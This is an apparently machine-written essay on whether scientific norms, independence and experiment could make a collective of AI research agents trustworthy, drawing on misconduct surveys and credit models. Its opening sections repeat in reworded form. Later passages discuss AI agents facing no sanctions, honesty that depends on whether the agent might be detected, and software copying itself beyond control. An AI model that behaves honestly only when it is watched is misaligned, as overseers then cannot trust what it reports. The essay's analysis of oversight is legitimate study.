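# Science as a collective reasoner, and whether AI researchers would keep its safeguards

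## The argument from science and the terms it uses

Scientists together know and work out far more than any one of them could. They make mistakes, grow attached to their own theories and compete for credit, yet the knowledge they produce together is more reliable than most of them are. Many philosophers and sociologists attribute this to the way scientists organise their work: they publish results, criticise one another, repeat experiments and give credit to whoever makes a discovery public first. A collective reasoner is a group like this, whose organised work reaches conclusions that no member could reach alone.

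Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) see a precedent in science. AI developers now run agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop to carry out long tasks. A large number of agents doing research together would form an AI research collective. Its members might be as unreliable as scientists, or more so, but these writers hope that good institutions could keep the collective honest anyway.

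### The steps of the argument

Writers who draw on the precedent tend to use only a step or two of the argument. In full it runs as follows.

1. Science reasons better than any person does.
2. Scientists, taken one at a time, are unreliable.
3. Three things make the whole reliable: norms of conduct, researchers' independence of one another, and regular contact with experiment.
4. An AI research collective could have the same safeguards.
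5. People could therefore trust what such a collective concluded.
6. Such a collective would perhaps also be safe for people.

Steps 5 and 6 are separate conclusions. Trusting a collective means believing its findings, while calling it safe means expecting that it will not use them to harm people. The physicists who built the first atomic bombs had their physics right, so true beliefs do not guarantee safety.

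Step 3 groups several causes together, and it matters a lot which of them contributes most. If it is experiment, a collective with good norms of discussion but no way to run experiments would still go wrong. If it is independence among members, a million copies of one model would be a poor substitute for a million people.

The collective in step 4 does not yet exist in full. The best-known description of it is in *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. He describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and can work on a task on its own for days or weeks. The computing power that trained the model could run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although the physical world or other software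 might slow them down. The copies could work separately on unrelated tasks or together as human colleagues do, perhaps with some groups specialising after extra training. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He uses the phrase to specify the level of AI he is discussing, and does not argue that scientific norms would make such a country safe. He then lists its dangers, starting with what goals the country has and whether it is hostile.

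### What science does better than a scientist

The most obvious advantage is memory. Most of what a scientist knows is lost when she dies, but journals and textbooks keep what a field has learned, and the next generation starts from there. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) uses the psychologist Michael Tomasello's term "cultural ratchet" for this accumulation of knowledge, which nobody has to reconstruct from the beginning. Its example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy.

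A collective can also handle a wider range of problems at once. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a survey by a group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of a hospital, which can treat many more kinds of illness than anybody who works in it. The survey lists several ways groups can outperform individuals. People can specialise, and teaching somebody a method usually takes less effort than leaving them to discover it. Members catch one another's bad ideas, and when many people estimate a quantity, their random errors tend to cancel.

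Psychologists have seen some of this in experiments, though with groups far smaller than a scientific field. In a 1932 study summarised by AI Impacts, Shaw found that groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals did, though nobody solved the last two problems. Most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer rejected them. When Taylor and Faust set problems in the style of "twenty questions" in 1952, groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. Woolley and colleagues found in 2010 that a group's success across different tasks was more closely related to how well its members coordinated than to their average or highest intelligence. These results support step 1 only loosely, because many of the puzzles had known answers, unlike most scientific questions.

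In other respects science has no advantage over a person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence: speed (a mind like ours that runs much faster), collective (a great many minds working together) and quality (a mind that thinks better than ours). AISafety.info's explainer *Are corporations superintelligent* concludes that companies come closest to the collective form. They excel at work that splits into many parallel, human-sized pieces, such as designing every part of a smartphone, but adding staff does not give them superhuman speed. The same is true of a scientific field. *Superintelligence 5*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, illustrates the limit with a search for a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner.

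Science is an incomplete precedent for Amodei's country, partly because the country would reason much faster. Cells in a dish would still take just as long to grow, so a collective that thought a hundred times faster than people would do far more reasoning between one experimental result and the next than any scientific community has done.

### Whether institutions count as superhuman

People disagree about whether to call this "superintelligence". The economist Glen Weyl says in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025) that superintelligence "is already all around us" in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, because they do things that humans cannot do on their own.

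Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online AI alignment reference, gives two reasons not to call corporations superintelligences. They are not epistemically efficient, meaning that people can find predictable errors in their estimates. They are also not instrumentally efficient, meaning that people can often see better ways for them to reach their own goals. A modern chess program is instrumentally efficient relative to an amateur, who should assume that any of its moves that looks like a blunder is really a good one. A reader's comment under the AI Impacts survey makes the same case and points out that a company's share price often jumps when it sacks its chief executive, because many investors had known for years that keeping him was a mistake. A second commenter replied that efficiency is relative, and that institutions still provide a historical record of people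 trying to constrain, in advance, something with considerable power and autonomy.

Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that organisations are not versatile enough. In remarks that appear in *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, he reserved the term for an agent at least as good as humans at just about every skill, and said an organisation that beat even the median human at all of them would be weird. The essay answers that organisations are far better than people at reaching their own goals.

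Science fails Arbital's tests too. A specialist can sometimes see that her field is wrong about something years before the field admits it, and corrections often start that way. But I doubt this matters much for the argument from science, because step 1 requires only that the community get further and make fewer errors than its members would alone.

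## The argument from science and the terms it uses

Scientists together know and work out far more than any one of them could. Individual scientists make mistakes, grow attached to their own theories and compete for credit, yet the knowledge they produce together is more reliable than most of them are. Many philosophers and sociologists attribute this to how scientists organise their work: they publish results, criticise one another, repeat experiments and credit whoever makes a discovery public first. Such a group is a collective reasoner, meaning that its organised work reaches conclusions that no member could reach alone.

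Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) see science as a precedent for an AI research collective, which would be a large population of agents doing research together. Agents, which AI developers now run, are language models with access to tools, working in a loop so that they can carry out long tasks. The agents might be as unreliable as scientists, or more so, but these writers hope that good institutions could keep the collective as a whole honest.

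### The steps of the argument

Writers who draw on the precedent tend to use only a step or two of the argument. In full it runs as follows.

1. Science reasons better than any person does.
2. Individual scientists are unreliable.
3. Norms of conduct, researchers' independence of one another and regular contact with experiment make the whole reliable.
4. An AI research collective could have the same safeguards.
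5. People could therefore trust what such a collective concluded.
6. Such a collective would perhaps also be safe for people.

Steps 5 and 6 are separate conclusions. Trusting a collective means believing its findings, but we should call it safe only if we also expect that it will not use them to harm people. True beliefs don't guarantee this, since the physicists who built the first atomic bombs had their physics right.

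Step 3 groups several causes together, and much depends on which matters most. If experiment matters most, a collective that has good norms of discussion but runs no experiments would still go wrong. A million copies of one model would be a poor substitute for a million people if independence matters most.

The collective in step 4 does not yet exist in full. Its best-known description is in *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. The computing power that trained the model could run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although the physical world or other software might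 slow them down. The copies could work separately on unrelated tasks or together as human colleagues do, perhaps with some groups specialising after extra training. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase he uses to specify the level of AI he is discussing. He then lists the dangers of such a country, starting with its goals and whether it is hostile, and does not argue that scientific norms would make it safe.

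### What science does better than a scientist

Memory is the plainest advantage. Most of what a scientist knows is lost when she dies, but journals and textbooks keep what a field has learned, and the next generation starts from there. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) use the psychologist Michael Tomasello's term "cultural ratchet" for this accumulation of knowledge, which nobody has to reconstruct from the beginning. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who ran grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy.

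A collective can also handle a wider range of problems at once than any of its members. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a survey by a group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of a hospital, which can treat many more kinds of illness than anyone who works there. The survey lists several advantages of groups. People can specialise, and teaching somebody a method usually takes less effort than leaving them to discover it. Members catch one another's bad ideas, and when many people estimate a quantity, their random errors tend to cancel.

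Psychologists have seen some of this in experiments. In a 1932 study that AI Impacts summarises, Shaw found that groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals did. Nobody solved the last two problems, but the suggestions that groups rejected along the way were mostly wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer rejected them. When Taylor and Faust set problems in the style of "twenty questions" in 1952, groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. Woolley and colleagues found in 2010 that a group's success across different tasks had more to do with how well its members coordinated than with their average or highest intelligence. These results support step 1 only loosely, because a few people working on a puzzle for an hour are very different from a discipline working for a century.

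In other respects science has little advantage over a person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom separates three forms of superintelligence: speed (a mind like ours that runs much faster), collective (a great many minds working together), and quality (a mind that thinks better than ours). AISafety.info's explainer *Are corporations superintelligent* applies this distinction to companies, which are closest to the collective form. They excel at work that splits into many parallel, human-sized pieces, such as designing every part of a smartphone, but no amount of hiring gives them superhuman speed. The same is true of a scientific field. *Superintelligence 5*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, points out that someone who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner.

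Amodei's "country of geniuses" would think much faster than human scientists, and science offers no precedent for that speed. Faster thinking doesn't make cells in a dish grow faster, so a collective that thought a hundred times faster than people would do far more reasoning between one experimental result and the next than any scientific community has done.

### Whether institutions count as superhuman

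People disagree about whether "superintelligence" is the right word for any of this. In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl says superintelligence "is already all around us" in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, because they do things that humans cannot do on their own.

*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital's online reference work on AI alignment, argues that corporations differ in kind from superintelligences. They are not epistemically efficient, meaning that people can find predictable errors in their estimates. Nor are they instrumentally efficient, meaning that people can often see a better way for a corporation to reach its own goals. A modern chess program is instrumentally efficient relative to an amateur, who should assume that any apparent blunder is a good move. A reader's comment under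 the AI Impacts survey makes the same case and points out that a company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive, because many investors had known for years that he was a mistake. A second commenter replied that efficiency is relative, and that institutions still provide a historical record of people trying to constrain, in advance, something with considerable power and autonomy.

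Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that organisations are not versatile enough for the term. In remarks that appear in *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, he reserves it for an agent at least as good as humans at just about every skill, and thinks an organisation that beat even the median human at all of them would be weird. The essay replies that organisations are far better than people at reaching their own goals.

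Science also fails Arbital's tests, because a specialist can sometimes see that her field is wrong about something years before the field admits it. This barely weakens the argument, since step 1 requires only that the community get further, and err less, than its members would alone.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, makes a different complaint in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He was answering the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, whom he read as saying that fears of AI are absurd because people really fear capitalism. Alexander grants that the two are alike. He writes that Facebook consists of people who know that offline friendships matter, but it has no incentive to act on that knowledge, and a future AI could be in a similar position. But the likeness doesn't establish what AI will do. Stars resemble fusion power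 plants, and nobody concludes from this that fusion plants are impossible. The same warning applies to the hopeful analogy, since a population of agents may look like a scientific community and still be unreliable unless the causes in step 3 carry over too.

The network scientist Petter Holme, in *The embers of collective intelligence in science*, doubts step 1. He looked for achievements that belong to science as a whole and amount to more than the sum of individual contributions. His best case is thermodynamics. Entropy began as an almost empty notion, roughly "that which never decreases", but everybody treated it as central, so people kept trying to give it content until Gibbs found a mathematical form that later became a foundation of information theory. Holme contrasts this with phlogiston, string theory and other concepts that he thinks led researchers into dead ends, and he sees glimmers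 of collective intelligence but much more "collective stupidity". He relies on impressions rather than measurements, and his standard is stricter than the argument requires, because a body of knowledge that is only the sum of many contributions is still beyond any one contributor. His point about the choice of topics is harder to answer, since norms that catch false claims may do nothing to stop a whole field from spending decades on a barren question.

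### Norms and other safeguards

The usual list of scientific norms comes from *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), by the American sociologist Robert Merton. It names four, now called the Mertonian norms. "Communism" means that results belong to everybody, so Henry Cavendish, who kept important discoveries to himself, drew disapproval as well as admiration. Universalism means that scientists judge the truth of claims by impersonal standards, so no Nazi race law could refute the process for making ammonia invented by Fritz Haber, a chemist of Jewish descent. Disinterestedness means that scientists do not bend their claims to their own advantage, as when a chemist reports that a rival's result held up. Organised scepticism means that the community withholds judgement until it has examined the evidence, even on matters that a church or state holds sacred. Geologists, for example, date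 rocks without deferring to scripture.

Merton's explanation of why scientists behave well matters more for AI than the list does. He found no satisfactory evidence that scientists are unusually honest. He attributed their conduct to "a distinctive pattern of institutional control of a wide range of motives". Fellow experts can check a result, so faking one is likely to backfire, and scientists have a self-interested reason to be honest as well as a duty. If he is right, a collective of AI agents might not need unusually virtuous members either.

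The evidence in the essay is thin. Merton inferred the norms from what scientists write and from their indignation at violations, and he asserted a "virtual absence of fraud" without counting cases. Surveys of how far scientists comply came later. He also held that the control depends on checking by qualified peers, and that the incentive to cheat returns where scientists deal mainly with laypeople, who cannot tell a sound claim from a spurious one. People facing a country of AI geniuses would be in the layperson's position and would depend on the agents to police one another.

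Scientists apply these norms through several practices. In peer review, other specialists judge a paper before a journal accepts it, and they may notice, for example, that a drug trial had no control group. Replication means testing a claim again with new data, as when a second laboratory recruits new volunteers for a memory experiment. Reproduction means getting the same result from the original data and code, as when an economist reruns a colleague's program and gets the same table. BITSS's *Merton’s norms and the Scientific Ethos*, part of a course on research transparency, connects organised scepticism with peer review and repeatable results, and asks whether a finding that nobody can replicate is credible.

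The priority rule is the convention that credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it public first. Newton and Leibniz, for example, fought over credit for the calculus. Merton tied the rule to common ownership, because recognition is the only property a scientist keeps in a discovery. She has to publish to get that recognition, so wanting it encourages her to share her work.

Researchers are independent when one being wrong does not make another more likely to be wrong in the same way. Two laboratories that weigh a sample on the same faulty scale are not independent in this respect, but they would be if they used scales from different makers. Mistakes that researchers share are called correlated errors, and they make agreement weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that *n* researchers each estimate a quantity with error variance *s*², and that the errors of any two have correlation *r*.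 The average of their estimates then has variance *rs*² + (1 − *r*)*s*²/*n*, a standard result in statistics. Adding researchers shrinks the second term but not the first. If *r* is 0.2, the variance stays above 0.2*s*² however many researchers there are, while five researchers with independent errors would already achieve a variance of 0.2*s*².

### Who applies the precedent to AI

In *The Scientific Community Metaphor* (1981), the MIT computer scientists Kornfeld and Hewitt proposed scientific communities as a model for computer programs. They held that the success of research depends critically on concurrency (many people working at the same time) and pluralism (conflicting views existing side by side). They developed a version of the programming language Ether in which parallel processes can propose, support or oppose a claim, much as scientists do. Kornfeld and Hewitt wanted machines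 that solve problems better, and did not ask whether people could trust a machine with aims of its own.

AI Impacts comes closer, in a survey that treats organisations as past attempts to build and control something more capable than a person. It asks whether every method of control works by limiting how well a group thinks, or whether some methods still work as the group becomes more intelligent. Step 4 needs methods of the second kind. AI Impacts leaves the question open and warns that the analogy has limits, because software, unlike people behind a fence, can copy itself elsewhere, and AI systems may work very differently from human brains.

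Evans and colleagues, who work with a Google research team, give the fullest recent statement of the argument in their essay. The main method for shaping models' behaviour, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child and argue that it cannot scale to billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment" instead, arguing that human societies rely more on lasting institutions with defined roles than on individual virtue, and that agents could do the same. A courtroom, for example, works because judge, attorney and jury are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. Under the proposal, one AI system would audit another. A labour department's system, for instance, might check a company's hiring algorithm for bias.

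This is Merton's idea again, but the examples are courtrooms, markets and bureaucracies rather than science. Evans and colleagues hold that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to play its role. In science, it matters a great deal whether the reviewer is a different mind from the author, because a reviewer with the author's blind spots will miss the author's mistakes. Their experimental evidence comes from their own study of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which produce something like an internal debate as they work, and which became more accurate when the researchers amplified it. That is evidence about how well a model solves problems, and it doesn't show whether a population of agents would keep to its institutions.

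In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, Holme replied to Evans and his colleagues that groups have mechanisms of stupidity as well as intelligence, and that the two may now be roughly in balance. He gives the falling returns on academic research as a possible sign of this. He would rather people stopped using human society to argue about AI, though he admits that he had just done so himself. Agents resemble people today because they were trained on human writing, but training them for profit, or for the citation counts by which academics rank each other, could soon make them less like people.

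## Surveys of whether scientists follow the norms

Merton thought scientists behave well mainly because their colleagues police them, perhaps more strictly than in any other field. Once the institution of science demands disinterested work, he wrote, scientists have an interest in conforming "on pain of sanctions". He thought those who have absorbed the norm also suffer psychological conflict when they break it. If he was right, most scientists should follow the norms most of the time, and colleagues should usually catch those who don't. Researchers have since tested both expectations, mainly by surveying scientists.

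### Interviews with the Apollo scientists

Ian Mitroff, of the University of Pittsburgh's business school, spent three and a half years of the Apollo programme studying 42 of the most prestigious scientists who worked on the moon rocks. He held 271 interviews between Apollo 11 and Apollo 16, according to the American Institute of Physics archive record *Ian I. Mitroff interviews with lunar scientists* (2008). In *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974), Mitroff concluded that scientists also live by a counternorm opposite to each of Merton's norms: secrecy, judging a claim by the reputation of whoever makes it, self-interest, and dogmatic attachment to one's own theories.

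Mitroff regarded the counternorms as more than misbehaviour. In a passage that Davis (2007) quotes, he doubts that science could have arisen from disinterestedness, universalism and shared results alone, and he thinks it would probably collapse if any norm operated without restraint. He might be right about dogmatism, because measurements are sometimes wrong, and a scientist who dropped her theory at the first contrary measurement would drop some good theories.

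Mitroff's subjects were elite scientists working on scarce samples during the space race, so they may have been more secretive and competitive than most scientists. Interviews like his can show that scientists hold and defend counternorms, but they don't reliably show how common the behaviour is.

### Ideals, own conduct and colleagues' conduct

*Normative dissonance in science* (Anderson, Martinson and De Vries, 2007) used a much larger sample of 3,247 early-career and mid-career scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The researchers posted the questionnaire in 2002, and 47% of recipients replied. They compared the norms that respondents endorsed with how respondents said they behaved and how they thought other scientists typically behaved.

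Most respondents endorsed the norms. They described their own behaviour as falling somewhat short of them and other scientists' behaviour as falling further short. On average, they thought other scientists followed the counternorms more than the norms. Scientists who described their field as competitive reported more counternormative behaviour than those who described it as cooperative.

Fifteen years later, *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) reported a similar gap in the Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity. The survey targeted every academic researcher in the Netherlands, and 6,813 completed it. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents gave their own commitment to scientific norms an average of 6.1 and gave their peers 4.2. The gap appeared in every field and at every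 academic rank.

These answers are hard to reconcile. The respondents are one another's colleagues, so if nearly all of them are as committed as they claim, it is odd that nearly all say they work among people who are not. One explanation is that people tend to think themselves more honest than their peers, which *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) calls the "Mohammed Ali effect". Another is that one secretive professor can lower a whole department's opinion of how scientists behave. The truth probably lies between the two sets of answers.

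Endorsement is the weakest evidence of the three, since it is easy to agree with a norm without following it. *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture* adapts its questions from Anderson's work and includes the statement "Researchers should openly share new findings with colleagues". A scientist can agree with that and still keep her best data to herself until she has published.

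### How many scientists admit to misconduct

Surveys of misconduct ask about specific acts. Most distinguish fabrication (inventing data) and falsification (distorting data or results) from questionable research practices, milder faults such as leaving out a study that did not work. Fanelli reviewed 21 surveys, most from the United States, and pooled the comparable results. About 2% of scientists admitted having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 4.5%). About 14% said they knew of a colleague who had done so. Up to 34% admitted to other questionable practices, and up to 72% had seen them in colleagues.

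The figure of 2% is probably too low. A scientist's career depends on a reputation for honesty, so she has good reason to deny misconduct even in an anonymous survey, and hardly any reason to confess to something she did not do. The figure also depends on wording, and fell to about 1% when Fanelli kept only the questions that used the words "fabrication" or "falsification". Scientists were more willing to say that they had modified results to improve the outcome than that they had reported results they knew to be untrue, so some evidently did not consider the improved data false. In one survey of trainees at the University of California, San Diego, 4.9% admitted to having modified results, but 81% said they would leave out, cherry-pick or invent data if it helped them get a grant or a publication.

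Surveys that ask about colleagues may instead overcount misconduct, because several people can report the same incident. Neither kind of survey measures the share of published findings that are false, because both count a scientist who cheated once the same as one who cheats in every paper.

Audits avoid some of these problems because the auditors look at the data themselves. Fanelli mentions routine audits by the US Food and Drug Administration between 1977 and 1990, which found flaws in 10% to 20% of studies. After these audits, 2% of clinical investigators were judged to have committed serious misconduct. The 2% figure happens to match the pooled admission rate, though the audits covered only medical research.

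These surveys also bear on Merton's claim that scientists police one another. In five of the surveys in Fanelli's review, respondents were asked what happened after they saw misconduct. Somebody acted on it in only about half the cases, and nobody asked whether the action worked. When the polling company Gallup surveyed NIH-funded scientists, 164 of them described 201 suspected incidents, and someone had reported 58% of these to officials. Yet the US government has confirmed fraud by only one scientist in 10,000 or one in 100,000, according to the two counts that Fanelli gives. If even 1% of scientists have committed fraud, very few of them have faced an official penalty. They may still have suffered informally, for example when colleagues stopped trusting their work, but surveys provide little evidence about that.

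### Getting more honest answers

In *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) tried to reduce respondents' incentive to lie. They wrote to almost 6,000 American psychologists, of whom 2,155 answered. They promised some of the psychologists a donation to charity that would grow with the truthfulness of their answers.

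Nobody could check the answers directly, so the researchers used a scoring rule, Prelec's Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent says whether she has used a practice and predicts what fraction of the others will say yes. The rule rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. If a fraction *x* of respondents give an answer and the geometric mean of all respondents' predictions for it is *y*, everyone who gave it scores log(*x*/*y*). The rule adds a separate score for accurate predictions.

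If everybody predicts that 25% will say yes and 40% do, a yes scores ln(0.40/0.25), about 0.47, and a no scores ln(0.60/0.75), about −0.22. Respondents can expect to score higher by answering honestly, because people tend to treat their own conduct as evidence about others. A psychologist who has dropped inconvenient measurements will usually think the practice more common than her colleagues do, so she expects more yes answers than the average prediction. One who has never done it expects more no answers than the average prediction. Prelec's proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes a large group whose members start from the same beliefs and expect one another to be honest. Few respondents would have worked through this reasoning, and the promise probably had its effect because they believed that lying would cost the charity money.

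John and colleagues report that the incentive raised admissions, especially for practices that psychologists considered harder to defend. This suggests that ordinary surveys underestimate the worst conduct the most.

John and colleagues also asked respondents how common each practice was and how honestly others would answer. For some practices, the resulting estimates approached 100%. But if half of psychologists admit to a practice, and respondents guess that only half of those who did it would admit it, the inferred rate of 100% depends entirely on that guess. Estimates also vary with the wording of the questions and the definition of prevalence. Fiedler and Schwarz changed both in 2016 and found that fewer than 10% of German psychologists had left out measures they had taken. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the original survey in Italy in 2017 and found a rate of 48% for the same practice.

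Gopalakrishna and colleagues used randomised response to ask about fabrication and falsification. In a simple version, each respondent secretly tosses a coin, answers honestly if it lands heads, and marks "yes" if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes is an admission, but the researchers can still estimate how many people are guilty. If a fraction *p* of people are guilty, the expected share of yes answers is ½ + *p*/2, so 54% yes would imply that 8% are guilty. The coin tosses add noise, so researchers need a large sample.

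The Dutch survey estimated that 8.3% of researchers had fabricated or falsified data in the previous three years (95% confidence interval 6.2% to 10.3%). This is about four times Fanelli's pooled figure, although many of the surveys he pooled asked about longer periods. The Dutch survey's privacy technique may explain part of the difference, but the same technique didn't raise admissions in a small survey of economists that Fanelli reviewed.

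Just over half of the Dutch respondents (51.3%) said they frequently engaged in at least one of eleven questionable practices. This figure is less alarming than it sounds because the list includes ordinary shortcomings, such as poor supervision of junior colleagues (15%) and inadequate notes (14.5%), as well as practices that distort the literature, such as not submitting valid negative results (17.5%). The response rate was about 21% at the eight institutions where the researchers could calculate it, and nobody knows whether those who didn't respond behave better or worse.

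A more recent study, *Why researchers cut corners* (Brooker, 2026), examines the norms separately, using survey answers from 3,050 researchers, mostly in Europe and the United States, collected in late 2024. Researchers more committed to universalism or organised scepticism reported fewer questionable practices (coefficients of −0.14 and −0.15), while commitment to sharing results had little association with them (−0.04). Those under more pressure to publish reported more questionable practices (0.12). All of these associations are small. The respondents had also volunteered after an earlier integrity survey, so they may care about the subject more than most researchers.

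### Norms as a vocabulary of justification

The British sociologist Michael Mulkay made a deeper objection in *Norms and Ideology in Science* (1976). Merton's claim that the norms make scientific knowledge reliable requires that scientists recognise the norms and that an effective system of control makes most of them conform. Mulkay thought the norms are better understood as a vocabulary that scientists use to justify what they have done, criticise rivals, and persuade outsiders that science can govern itself. The vocabulary is flexible enough to defend opposite actions. A laboratory can defend publishing at once as sharing its results, or holding them back for a year as being properly sceptical of its own work.

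The surveys fit this view quite well, since people who used the norms mainly to judge others would rate themselves high and their colleagues low. The view also weakens some of Merton's evidence. After 93 German scientists and scholars published a manifesto in 1914, scientists on both sides of the war accused the enemy's researchers of nationalistic bias and dishonesty. Merton argued that such accusations presuppose the norm of universalism and so reaffirm it. Mulkay could accept this and add that the norm didn't prevent the nationalistic behavior.

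But a norm that people use only to judge others can still affect how they themselves behave. *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists* quotes the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's description of norms as "standards by which actual behavior is judged". A scientist who expects colleagues to judge her by a standard has a reason to meet it even if she privately rejects it. *Debunking the Myth of Value-Neutral Virginity* uses similar reasoning to predict that scientists will break a rule often, and barely hide it, if their colleagues ignore violations the way city dwellers ignore jaywalking.

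The Dutch survey gives this reply some support. Researchers who thought reviewers were more likely to detect questionable practices were less likely to have fabricated or falsified data, with 37% lower odds for each standard deviation increase in the perceived likelihood of detection. But they were no less likely to engage in the questionable practices. Perhaps a reviewer who notices a missing limitation only asks for a revision, whereas one who notices invented data can end a career. The causation could also run the other way, because people who get away with fabrication learn that reviewers miss things. And fear of exposure doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because Gopalakrishna and colleagues found no such association for detection by collaborators, who often see the raw data.

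Belief in the norms also seems to have some effect on conduct. In the Dutch data, stronger commitment went with lower odds of misconduct (21% lower per standard deviation, though the confidence interval just includes no effect) and of frequent questionable practices (12% lower). Mulkay's defenders can answer that someone who wants to look good will claim high ideals and deny bad conduct in the same questionnaire.

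Science has produced a great deal of reliable knowledge despite this rule-breaking. Either partial compliance with the norms is enough, or much of that reliability comes from something else in step 3 of the argument, such as experiment. These surveys can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers did not check whether fields with better conduct also produced more reliable results.

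### AI agents without sanctions

A language model is trained on many descriptions of how scientists ought to behave, and can state the norms as well as a professor can. This is even weaker evidence that it will follow them than a scientist's endorsement is, because an AI agent may lose nothing by breaking them. A scientist caught inventing data loses the reputation she needs for future work. If a company starts an agent for one task and then shuts it down, the agent has no future work that depends on its reputation, and other copies of the same model may never learn what happened to it.

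The company can retrain the model, but training changes what the model is disposed to do, so it is more like forming a conscience than threatening a penalty. A research collective that relied on training alone would depend on its members' character, and Merton's explanation would no longer apply to it.

Developers could try to build in sanctions by giving each agent a lasting identity and a public record of which of its results held up, and by cutting off computing time for agents whose results fail. This would deter an agent only if the prospect of losing computing time changed its choices, which is not a safe assumption. It could still help without deterring anyone, by removing unreliable agents from the collective. Either way, other members or people would have to detect the bad results first, and human scientists' record of doing so is not very encouraging.

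An AI agent's conduct is easier to observe than a scientist's. Fanelli noted that in many cases only researchers themselves know whether they or their colleagues have distorted data. A developer can log every command that an agent runs and give it the same task hundreds of times, sometimes with a reviewer checking the work and sometimes without. Comparing the results would show how much the agent's honesty depends on the chance of detection, provided it could not tell that it was being tested.

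## Models of credit and how researchers divide their work

Merton thought institutions could keep self-interested scientists honest. Some philosophers and economists go further and argue that science does better because its members want credit. They rely mostly on mathematical models, describing a community of researchers in a few equations and calculating how likely the community is to find an answer. A model can show that selfishness would help under certain conditions, but not that real laboratories meet those conditions, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

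### Kitcher's chemists

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines a community of chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build toy models. They all agree that a chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays, so they all use them. Only model building would have worked, so "they are still working on the problem".

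Each chemist chose sensibly, but the community did badly, because the hundredth crystallographer adds almost nothing and the first model builder would have added a lot. A "philosopher-monarch" who controlled everyone's work would have put some chemists on the less promising method. Kitcher thinks a community also benefits when some people work on the less promising theory. In the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, yet geology was better off because a few people, such as Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift.

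A scientist can believe one theory and work on another, but Kitcher argues that if she only wants true beliefs for herself, she has no reason to spend years on a theory she thinks is probably false. She would need to care about what the community eventually learns, or to want something else, such as a prize.

Kitcher imagines a neighbouring country whose chemists are "ruthless egoists" who want the prize for discovering the structure. If a method works, everyone using it is equally likely to win, so a chemist's chance is the probability that her method succeeds divided by the number of people using it. A method that is likely to work can still give each chemist a low chance of winning if many people use it, so some of the egoists switch to building models.

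### A worked example

Suppose that ten researchers choose between two methods. Method A succeeds with probability 0.7(1 − 0.5ⁿ) when *n* people work on it, and method B with probability 0.4(1 − 0.5ⁿ). The first person on a method contributes half of what it can ever offer, the second a quarter, and so on. Assume that the methods succeed or fail independently, and that researchers on a successful method share its credit equally. (Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed, which would rule out these particular numbers.)

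If *a* and *b* are the two methods' chances of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

| Researchers on A / B | Chance that someone succeeds | Expected credit per head on A | Expected credit per head on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 0.699 | 0.070 | none |
| 9 / 1 | 0.759 | 0.078 | 0.200 |
| 8 / 2 | 0.788 | 0.087 | 0.150 |
| 7 / 3 | 0.801 | 0.099 | 0.117 |
| 6 / 4 | 0.806 | 0.115 | 0.094 |
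| 5 / 5 | 0.803 | 0.136 | 0.078 |

The best split is six researchers on A and four on B. Researchers who want credit end up at 7/3, because someone on B can raise her expected credit from 0.094 to 0.099 by becoming the seventh person on A. After that no one gains by moving. Anyone who left A would drop back to 0.094, and anyone who left B would lose even more. The 7/3 split does less than half a percentage point worse than the best split and about ten points better than having everyone on A. Most of that ten-point gain comes from the first one or two people on B.

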